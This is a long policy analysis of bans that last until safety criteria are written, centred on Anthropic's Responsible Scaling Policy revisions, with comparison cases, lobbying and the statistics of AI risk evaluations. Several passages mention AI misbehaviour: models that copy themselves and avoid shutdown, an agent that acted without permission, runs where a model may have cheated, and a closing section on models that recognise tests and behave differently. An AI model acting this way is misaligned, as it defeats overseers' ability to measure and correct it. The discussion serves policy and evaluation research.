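Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for harmless systems such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to add much risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

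Each level required two sets of safeguards. Anthropic had to have containment measures, mainly security against theft of the model's weights, before it trained a model at that level, and deployment measures before anyone, including its own staff, used the model. The safeguards on an ASL-3 model would have to prevent world-class experts from extracting seriously harmful information, even after dozens of hours of trying on each dangerous subject.

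Anthropic also designed its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. It measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the amount of computation a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. It planned to test after every fourfold increase, and aimed for tests that would trigger at a sixth of the effective compute it considered dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, so the tests trigger at 100. If Anthropic tests a model at 99 units and finds nothing, it tests again at 396, which is still below 600. The method works only if the company can estimate fairly well the level at which a model becomes dangerous.

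### A deadline that depended on the company's own progress

Anthropic thought any detailed definition of ASL-4 written in 2023 would soon be out of date. It offered only guesses about what might qualify, such as a model that could copy itself and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely. It promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Before it first trained an ASL-3 model, it had to describe ASL-4 capabilities and write tests for their warning signs. It could leave the safeguards until later. But if a model came close to ASL-4, Anthropic had to stop training until it had defined the level and put the containment measures in place.

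This was close to a pure placeholder ban, and it would stay in force if the criteria were late. But Anthropic wrote the criteria, judged whether its models met them, and was also the company the ban restricted. EPA knew that the hard hammer would take effect on May 8, 1990, whereas Anthropic's deadline would arrive whenever its own researchers built a capable enough model. A company in that position can postpone the deadline by deciding that its latest model isn't capable enough to trigger it.

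Anthropic's existing business would have continued during a pause, with customers keeping the models they already had. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop training new ones.

The board could change the policy after consulting an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also said it might loosen the restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was close to causing a global catastrophe with AI. Even so, it presented the promise to pause as serious. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, calls it perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

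### What changed in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) logs the changes up to version 2.2. In version 2.0, from October 2024, the company stopped relying on tests chosen in advance. Instead, it had to make a case that each model was far enough below the thresholds, or else treat the model as having crossed them. But Anthropic also dropped the sixfold safety margin, because the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large it should be. It lengthened the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying that frequent tests had left its teams too little time to improve them.

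The same version made it easier for Anthropic to lower its safeguards. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organization GovAI, that the company no longer needed an extreme emergency to do so. It could lower them if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world.

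Version 2.1, from March 31, 2025, dropped the promise to define each level's tests by the time models reached the level below. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities don't naturally fall into levels, so it would reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It activated ASL-3 safeguards less than two months later, so it withdrew the promise at about the time it came due.

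Anthropic had done part of the work by then. Version 2.1 described two thresholds beyond ASL-3. A model would cross one if it could help a team of biologists with new PhDs approach the abilities of a world-class state weapons program. The other was an acceleration of AI progress that fit two years of normal improvement into one. Anthropic estimated normal improvement at 35-fold a year in effective compute, so the threshold was 35 times 35, or roughly a thousandfold, in a year.

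But the company said little about ASL-4 safeguards beyond requiring security that could stop state-level thieves, and left the details to "a future update". It had postponed the deadline for describing the safeguards, but still had to do so before training or deploying a model that reached the threshold.

On May 14, 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that Anthropic no longer had to protect model weights from employees with access to the systems that process them. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company argued that few employees could steal a model, and that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get around a public model's safeguards than to obtain stolen weights. This is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month it had to meet it. An outside regulator could have made the same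 change without raising as much suspicion about its motives.

### What the policy achieved

ASL-3 is the best evidence that the policy worked. To meet it, Anthropic built classifiers, which are programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and kept improving them, at what Anthropic (2026) called a reasonable cost. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, said the policy had helped persuade teams with other priorities to cooperate on the classifiers.

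OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. California, New York and the EU have since drawn on the idea in rules requiring frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

Most of this is Anthropic's own account, which can't show which safeguards the company would have built without the promise. Still, the ASL-3 experience resembles EPA's success with hazardous waste. Engineers could build the required safeguards, and Anthropic had a product to release once they did.

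### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0, which removed the general promise to pause. One reason was what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, since someone who can answer questions about a virus may still be unable to grow it.

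Anthropic therefore supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people do real biological work in a laboratory. Its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to treat a model as dangerous when the evidence was ambiguous. That was tolerable at ASL-3 because the safeguards were manageable. At ASL-4, the same rule might have forced Anthropic into a long pause on evidence too weak to persuade governments or other companies to join. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it argue for action across the industry, but it found that governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.

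The company also argued that it might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. It quoted a report by RAND, a research organization, which says that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". But RAND calls that standard SL5. Williams and Freund equate the old ASL-4 security standard with the less demanding SL4, so the quotation doesn't show that ASL-4 was impossible to meet.

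Anthropic said that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic could have solved its problem by writing an ASL-4 standard that was easy to meet, and few outsiders could have stopped it. The company said it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

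| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the next criteria are due | ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model | Safeguards before training or deploying a model that reaches the threshold | No deadline |
| If safeguards are late | Pause training | Use temporary safeguards or withdraw the model; pause training of equally capable models until security is ready | No general duty to pause |
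| How competitors affect the promise | Anthropic may loosen it in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower safeguards if a competitor's lack of them poses a serious risk | Anthropic promises delays only if it has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards |

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promised to keep its ASL-3 protections, but moved SL4 security to the list of industry recommendations. It also dropped a promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, it would explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals. It might still cover some of this in its new Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. In them, it has to assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that danger.

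Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals such as finding weaknesses in its systems more effectively than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program. It grades its own progress and can miss a goal without having to delay a model.

### Whether it was ever a commitment

The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep the old promise, but he argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. His evidence includes a reply from Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, to a critic who complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger said the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong,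 said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to its commitments even if it was later tempted to abandon them.

Anthropic could rewrite its safety policy at any time by a vote of its own board, so Habryka and other critics conclude that the policy was never a commitment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said he had never given the policy any credence.

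Karnofsky replied that he had never expected the policy to produce a long voluntary pause. He had wanted companies to try out safety practices that governments could later require by law, and he had expected big revisions. He also thinks companies know too little to make rigid promises wisely, since a promise that looked sensible in 2023 might later force a choice that makes nobody safer. Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that the conditions would never change. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic employee, said the company had misjudged how much progress there would be on policy and coordination.

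The 2023 text partly supports both sides. Anthropic said it would revise the policy and explained how. But it also said it expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a new level or adjusting the tests. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the promise to pause would remain. Karnofsky's defense describes what he hoped for, but he was not at Anthropic when it made the promise, and his hopes don't establish what the company led others to believe.

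The two sides are closer on what Anthropic should have done next. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, though he wanted the company held accountable for breaking its promise. Williams and Freund reached a similar view after a "rather negative" first reaction. They considered three options: Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception for competitors, or drop it openly. They preferred the last, partly because the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't.

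They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, but Anthropic probably won't attract either by publishing a report in which it admits a high risk and defends the release. Other companies might also copy the weaker promises without publishing similar reports. They argue that if the problem is that no company can safely stop alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

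Anthropic could also have made the policy harder to change, for example by requiring the trust's consent to weaken a safeguard instead of only its advice. As of July 2026, the board still had the final say.

### Promised delays and actual ones

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records four more revisions between April and July. In April the company gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising to show fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and promised to show them to at least 200 employees instead.

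The policy still contains some conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a careless competitor could end the delay by catching up.

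A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, and admitted that it had been hard to apply. If AI tools kept progress at its usual rate when it would otherwise have slowed to a third of that, they would have tripled the pace of research. Under the July wording, this would not meet the second test, because overall progress would not have accelerated.

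In April Anthropic also added that it might consider pausing for reasons outside these promises. By September it had paused. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that became public at the end of July. In one of them, its model Claude Mythos 5 had acted without permission.

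In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads the field (Quartz, 2026). It said a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. In September, its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slower progress. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

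Anthropic then slowed down without waiting for the others. On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended. No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

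The delay has a minimum length but apparently no published test for ending it. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Late work would therefore prolong the delay, as it would have under the 2023 policy, but outsiders don't know how much security or alignment is enough.

Amodei also said Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, but he doesn't appear to have set an end date or a score the filters must reach. Under a third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, and the wait doesn't depend on what the company learns in the meantime.

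These decisions complicate the critics' case, because Anthropic twice stopped training after dropping its general promise to do so. In April Mowshowitz said he would publicly admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost, though six weeks may not be long enough to count. Anthropic could use its next Risk Report to explain what satisfied it. That report should appear by February 2027, since the company published one in August.

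## How the bans affected innovation and lobbying

The drafters of the eight rules answered the same five questions in very different ways.

| Case | Who writes the criteria | By when | If they are late | Existing activity | Evidence while the gate is shut | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste | EPA | Fixed dates, 1986 to 1990 | Ban takes effect, with a softer rule for some wastes until May 1990 | Burial legal until each date; variances after that | Treatment plants keep running | EPA issued its last scheduled rule in May 1990 |
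| Supersonic flight | FAA | No date until 2025; now June 2027 | Ban continues | No airline service to exempt | Civil tests need special authorization | FAA proposed a limit in July 2026; ban still applies |
| Deep-sea mining | ISA Council | July 2023 | Council must "consider and provisionally approve" plans | No commercial mining to exempt | Exploration and test mining allowed | No code and no approved mine |
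| E-cigarettes | FDA, product by product | 180 days per application | Product stays illegal | FDA tolerated older products during review | Studies allowed | 45 authorizations by May 2026; large illegal market |
| EU AI Act | CEN and CENELEC | April 2025, then extended | Rules start anyway | Exempt until significantly redesigned | Sales continue | Legislators postponed the rules by 12 to 16 months |
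| California toys | Nobody | No date | Ban ends in 2031 | No exemption for sellers | Research on existing toys allowed | Not yet in force |
| US frontier bills | Energy Department, a new department or Congress | 360 days for S. 2938's recommendations; otherwise no date | Two pauses continue; S. 2938 still allows release | Existing data centers keep running under S. 4214 | S. 2938 requires testing; the Sanders-Casar bill stops development | None enacted |
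| Anthropic (2023 policy) | Anthropic | Before training an ASL-3 model | Training pauses | Current models stay on sale | Tests on existing models continue | Met ASL-3, then dropped the general promise |

Hazardous waste is the only case in which the regulator finished nearly all the standards by the final deadline. It is also the only case in which the regulator could not move the deadlines and industry faced harsh consequences if the regulator missed them. But EPA could base its standards on treatments that already worked, so the deadlines don't fully explain the result.

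Having people who know the technology write the standards did not prevent delay. European standards bodies, which draw on industry engineers, missed their deadline. Anthropic withdrew the deadline it had set for itself, even though it knew its own models better than any regulator could.

Officials also seem more willing to postpone a deadline when companies are already in business. The FDA and the EU's legislators both postponed deadlines that would have hurt existing sellers. The bans on supersonic flights between American cities and on deep seabed mining have lasted for decades, and no company was doing either when they began. Hazardous waste is the exception, because the deadlines mostly held even though thousands of factories depended on burial. The variances probably helped, since they meant Congress didn't have to change the deadlines for everyone.

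Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations, and they are not a random sample. A ban that produced a standard within a year would attract little attention afterward, so well-known cases probably overstate how often bans lead to long delays. The toy ban hasn't started and Congress hasn't passed any of the frontier bills, so neither has results yet. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the bans, either. Airlines might have rejected supersonic aircraft because of fuel costs, and seabed mining might have been unprofitable under any code.

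### Activity that stopped

A ban most directly stops the activity it forbids, which is a loss only if the activity was worth more than the harm it caused. Two studies of medical devices seem to disagree about that balance. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers finds that when the FDA relaxed its rules for some devices, companies, especially smaller ones, produced more and better new technology. Severe injuries and other serious adverse events did not increase. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* compares American and European rules and estimates that, counting the benefits to both buyers and sellers, American testing requirements are about as strict as they should be and Europe could gain from more testing.

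The two findings are compatible. Rogers studied targeted deregulation, and a sensible regulator would first deregulate the devices it understands best. Testing is worth more when buyers can't yet tell whether a product works, as is usually the case when a legislature bans something until a standard exists.

Even a temporary ban can reduce the reward for inventing something, because the patent keeps running while its owner waits for permission to sell. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes an economic model in which up to three extra years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13%. The figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Until recently, the claim that slow European device rules reduced innovation rested mostly on companies' own reports.

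### Investment that waited for the rules

Uncertainty about a future rule can delay even a project that looks profitable. Suppose a company could spend $10 million now on a production line. The coming standard has a 50% chance of allowing its design. If it does, the line will bring in $30 million. Otherwise the line will be worthless. Building now gives an expected profit of $5 million. If the company waits for the standard, it spends the money only if the standard allows its design, so its expected profit rises to $10 million.

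The company should therefore wait unless waiting costs it more than $5 million. If it could already sell the product, lost sales might easily cost that much. Under a placeholder ban it can't sell anything yet, so by waiting it loses only the time needed to build the line after the standard appears.

The best evidence on unclear criteria comes from *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017), which studies how the FDA approves high-risk medical devices such as pacemakers. Companies can't sell these devices without approval. An earlier and fuller version, in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern, 2014), covers 847 devices over three decades. Stern compared the first device in each FDA product category with the next one whose maker applied after the first was approved, adjusting for the company, medical specialty and year, among other things.

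First entrants spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in the approval process than later entrants. Stern estimates that having money tied up for that long adds about 7 percent to the cost of bringing a device to market. For drugs, early entrants had a slight advantage. The FDA has regulated drugs for much longer than devices and has more uniform requirements for them.

To test whether the extra months simply reflect the time reviewers need to understand a new technology, Stern looked at 183 heart and blood-vessel devices. Some were new in the FDA's classification but used technology the agency already knew, such as later designs of implantable defibrillators that received new product codes. Being the first device in a product code still added five to seven months, while being first with a technology had no statistically significant effect. But the sample contained only eight groups of related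 technology, and one of Stern's estimates for new technology is consistent with anything from about 12 months faster to 10 months slower. New technology could therefore still cause substantial delays.

Stern then examined four guidance documents, published from 2008 to 2010, in which the FDA explained how it would judge certain devices, including drug-coated stents. Stern matched each device with two similar ones for which the agency had published no guidance. Approval times fell by 6.1 months, or 41 percent, after publication. This result is less certain than the one for first entrants, because only 15 of the 64 applications came after the guidance and the FDA chose which devices to cover.

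The FDA had also approved several devices of each kind before it wrote the guidance. An agency that has banned a product may have no earlier approvals to learn from, so it would have to base its criteria on weaker evidence to publish them sooner.

Stern's main results cover approval times, not how many devices companies decided not to develop. Small private firms made up 7 to 17 percent of first entrants and 14 to 23 percent of later ones, depending on the definition of a small private firm. That fits the idea that unclear rules discourage companies with little money, but the difference was statistically weak.

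*Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) reviews wider research and concludes that uncertainty about rules discourages investment more consistently than regulation itself does. It finds mixed evidence on the GDPR, the EU data protection law that critics of AI regulation often cite. After the GDPR took effect, American investors made 13% fewer venture capital deals in the EU, according to Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), though the pullback later eased. The law imposed new duties and left companies unsure how to meet them, so this figure can't show how much of the drop was due to uncertainty.

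There is less evidence on AI companies. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) cites studies and surveys that link uncertainty about the AI Act to hesitant investment. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% had not. The main reasons for these changes were data handling and safety checks, so the survey provides little evidence about the effect of missing standards. No study appears to compare AI companies that are waiting for criteria with similar companies that already have them.

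### Work aimed at the rule

Regulation can also change what companies try to invent. Some "technology-forcing" rules set a target that existing products can't meet and leave companies to work out how to meet it. A literature review by ITIF (2011), a US technology think tank, gives the example of vehicle emissions targets, which led companies to develop products that complied, and calls this "compliance innovation". Companies may instead invent something that a narrow rule doesn't cover. For example, a bank might respond to regulation of checks by developing electronic transfers.

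Under a placeholder ban, engineers have to guess what the eventual standard will require, whereas a carmaker with an emissions target knows what its engineers have to achieve. The safest guess is often the strictest standard anyone could adopt. Boom Supersonic designed for that standard when it tried to keep its sonic boom from reaching the ground at all, which meant giving up much of the aircraft's speed. Anthropic's engineers had a clearer target when they built the ASL-3 classifiers, because the company had already described what the safeguards needed to withstand.

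Work on compliance can displace more ambitious research. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen report that some companies moved from radically new products to smaller improvements after the GDPR took effect. They suggest that uncertainty about how to comply may explain part of the shift.

### Who gains when the criteria are late

As in the headband example, delay in writing the criteria hurts the companies a ban stops if the ban lasts until the criteria exist, but can help them if the ban ends automatically. This assumes the government enforces the ban, which it has often failed to do with e-cigarettes.

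Companies may want finished criteria even if they could go ahead without them, because investors may not fund a project without knowing its final rules. That is probably why The Metals Company pressed for a finished mining code.

When the EU's standards were late, companies could also ask legislators to postpone the rules themselves. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) says that, since the Commission's first call for evidence, the trade group had raised concerns that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies. ACT welcomed the amendment, which it said addressed several of these concerns.

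The Good Lobby, an advocacy group, says the delay is not a solution. It argues that uncertainty about which rules and authorities apply is harder on small organizations, because large technology companies can afford lawyers and consultants to work it out. Both groups could be right, since the postponement spares a small company some expense in 2026 but may also mean the company has to design its products for another year without knowing how an authority will judge them.

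### Why some companies want strict criteria

A costly standard can help a large company if it hurts smaller competitors more. Suppose a required safety test costs $5 million per product. A company that sells a million units pays $5 per unit, while a newcomer that sells 50,000 pays $100. If the test keeps newcomers out and the large company can then raise its price by $8 without losing customers, it earns an extra $3 per unit after paying for the test.

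The e-cigarette case partly fits this pattern, since most authorizations went to brands owned by large tobacco companies. But subsidiaries of two of those companies are now suing over the FDA's application rule. An expensive test does little to protect the companies that pass it if competitors can sell without passing it.

Stern's dissertation also contains evidence that companies do not always try to block their rivals. The FDA asks committees of outside experts to vote on new products. Committee members with recent financial ties to industry were 18 percent more likely to vote for a new device. The difference came from members with ties to one company voting for a competitor's product. Stern suggests that an approval could make the process easier for the company that had paid the expert, which could then apply under criteria its rival had helped to establish. Members with industry ties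 may also be more optimistic about new technology.

Companies that sell testing or compliance services have a reason to lobby for rules, because a rule can create their market. Waste treatment companies did this in the 1980s through the Hazardous Waste Treatment Council, and AI auditors could do the same. Illinois has passed SB 315, which will require outside audits of frontier AI developers from 2028, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that represents startups. So far there is little public sign of auditors campaigning for such laws as the Council did.

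Testing companies don't always benefit when a standard is finished. Under the EU AI Act, an outside assessor of face recognition software would earn more if the harmonised standards remained unfinished, because providers could assess their own systems once the standards were available.

### AI money and the choice of rule-maker

Much of the AI industry's recent political spending is about which government should write the rules. Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, were on opposing sides in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races.

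Donors to the super PAC Leading the Future include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that super PACs with such backing aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive gave $1 million to Public First. Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of the money went to elections.

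If Congress overrode state laws before writing its own criteria, AI companies could operate without meeting either. This would be the reverse of a placeholder ban. A company that expected Congress to be slow would have good reason to support the override.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who helped write New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. The two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, by Sledge's count. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In November, most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost. The spending did not reliably win elections, but it may still influence legislators who want to avoid a well-funded opponent.

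Companies also lobby more directly over the content of standards. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). That total includes lobbying on AI safety standards, export controls and cybersecurity, so it doesn't show how much went to standards alone.

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar ones. Engine reports that OpenAI described the bill as "reverse federalism", in which a few large states in effect set a national standard. OpenAI may have wanted to burden smaller competitors, but it already has to follow similar laws in California and New York, so it would also benefit from a third state copying them.

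### How well the charge of capture holds up

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to dominate its regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation, which operates mainly for their benefit. The article describes AI as especially vulnerable to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

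Public comments on federal AI policy suggest that businesses are not overwhelming officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 comments on 40 sets of federal AI proposals and requests for information. Comments from universities, governments and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

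Businesses also weren't unusually likely to cite their own work. 38 organizations produced over half of the self-citations, and they included civil society groups and universities as well as companies. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators.

Counting citations may miss what makes a company influential. An AI developer can describe an unpublished test of its own model without citing anything, and an official may have no other source for that information. Tran and colleagues also counted trade associations separately from businesses. The associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual companies, so a company may leave the detailed argument to its association. The researchers also point out that industry has large advantages in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media.

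*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) disputes the capture theory on different grounds. It argues that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, and have more often used existing regulations to their advantage. The paper still opposes a central government regulator for AI, partly because many other interest groups could try to influence it.

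Regulatory capture is a greater concern where companies help write the criteria. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act gives industry a substantial role in developing its technical standards and codes of practice, and leaves providers considerable discretion over how to comply. These arrangements give companies an opportunity for capture but don't prove that they have used it, and a standard that companies like might also be a good one.

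To tell the difference, researchers would need to know who proposed each requirement, what evidence supported it, and which stricter alternatives the committee rejected. Tran and colleagues could study American comments because federal agencies post most of them online. A similar study of JTC 21 would be difficult without the transparency that the EU's Ombudswoman has asked for.

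## Whether AI evaluations can support a pass mark

Even a standards committee with no ties to industry would need tests good enough to support its decisions. A limit on lead in liquid waste works because any competent laboratory can measure lead. An AI law might let a company release a model only if the model can't substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. Someone would have to turn that condition into a test with a passing score.

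### Turning a test into a legal criterion

The test would have to measure the danger itself, or something closely tied to it. Anthropic's quick biology tests, for example, didn't show whether a model could help someone with laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a more direct method. Novices work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and researchers measure how much the model improves their success rate. Even this method probably has to leave out the most dangerous steps.

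In coding, people can check how well a score reflects what it should measure. SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, uses automated tests to score the changes that AI agents make to software. Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in METR's *Notes* that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) describes a much bigger gap between benchmarks and real work. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from benchmark scores gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. Because these ratios rely on extrapolations, METR's direct measurements may be closer to the truth. A test that exaggerates ability would err on the side of caution, but it would also keep some harmless models off the market.

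Different testers should also get the same result. An AI agent needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff choose a scaffold by trying the model on a small set of practice tasks. After the main test, several people review the runs in which the model may have cheated and change the scores if necessary. Another competent team could make different choices and get a different score, so a law would have to specify those choices or provide a way to settle disagreements.

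Testers need to draw out the model's full ability. A poor scaffold, or too low a limit on how much text the model may produce while working, makes the model look safer than it is. A company usually tries hard to score well on a benchmark it plans to advertise, but it has no such reason to try hard on a test that could block a release. Regulators could require companies to put the same effort into both.

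Someone must then justify the threshold. Suppose 10% of novices complete the simulation without the model and 14% complete it with the model. The trial doesn't show whether an increase of four percentage points is too much, because that depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how much harm they would do. EPA avoided a similar question by basing its waste limits on the best treatment available. That approach wouldn't work for a dangerous ability, since a developer can always reduce it further by making the model less useful. It might work for safeguards, because a regulator could require every company to match the best filters already in use.

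Finally, regulators need to know how often the test would pass a dangerous model and how often it would fail a safe one.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers send a model *n* independent requests for dangerous help, and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the result, called the 95% upper bound, statisticians usually set this chance at 5% and solve for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*.

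If a model gives no dangerous help in 3,000 trials, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the model could still help with 1,000 of the next million dangerous requests from users. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a failure.

A low average failure rate also gives little protection against a persistent attacker. If a model fails once in every 1,000 attempts and somebody tries 3,000 times, the chance of at least one failure is 95%.

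A law could require zero failures in 3,000 trials, but the result would depend heavily on luck:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% |

If regulators accept a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a model with half that rate would still fail the test 78% of the time. A longer test would be fairer. With 17,000 trials and up to ten failures allowed, the safer model would pass about 76% of the time, while a model that fails 1 in 1,000 trials would pass only 5% of the time.

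The law would also have to limit retakes. A model with a 5% chance of passing has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, assuming each attempt uses new questions. Unless companies must report every attempt, a regulator might see only the successful one.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers ask 100 questions 30 times each, and the model always answers a given question the same way, they have only 100 useful trials and the bound is 3%. METR's results suggest this is a real problem. On tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. METR runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs, but those runs provide much less information than 1,000 different tasks would.

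In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each level of difficulty. The 3/*n* rule gives the same number for a 1% failure rate. The tasks would also need to be almost free of errors, because if errors made 2% of them impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%.

### When real use differs from the test

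A test result with no failures applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Suppose 1% of real requests use a trick the testers never tried, and the model fails on one in ten of those. That alone causes one failure in every 1,000 real requests, and the testers would miss these failures however many times they repeated their own questions.

A model that recognizes tests causes a worse problem. If it recognized 99% of the questions and always refused those, only 30 of 3,000 trials would show how it normally behaves. Thirty trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate, a hundred times higher than the bound the testers thought they had. The testers couldn't correct for this, because they wouldn't know how many questions the model had recognized.

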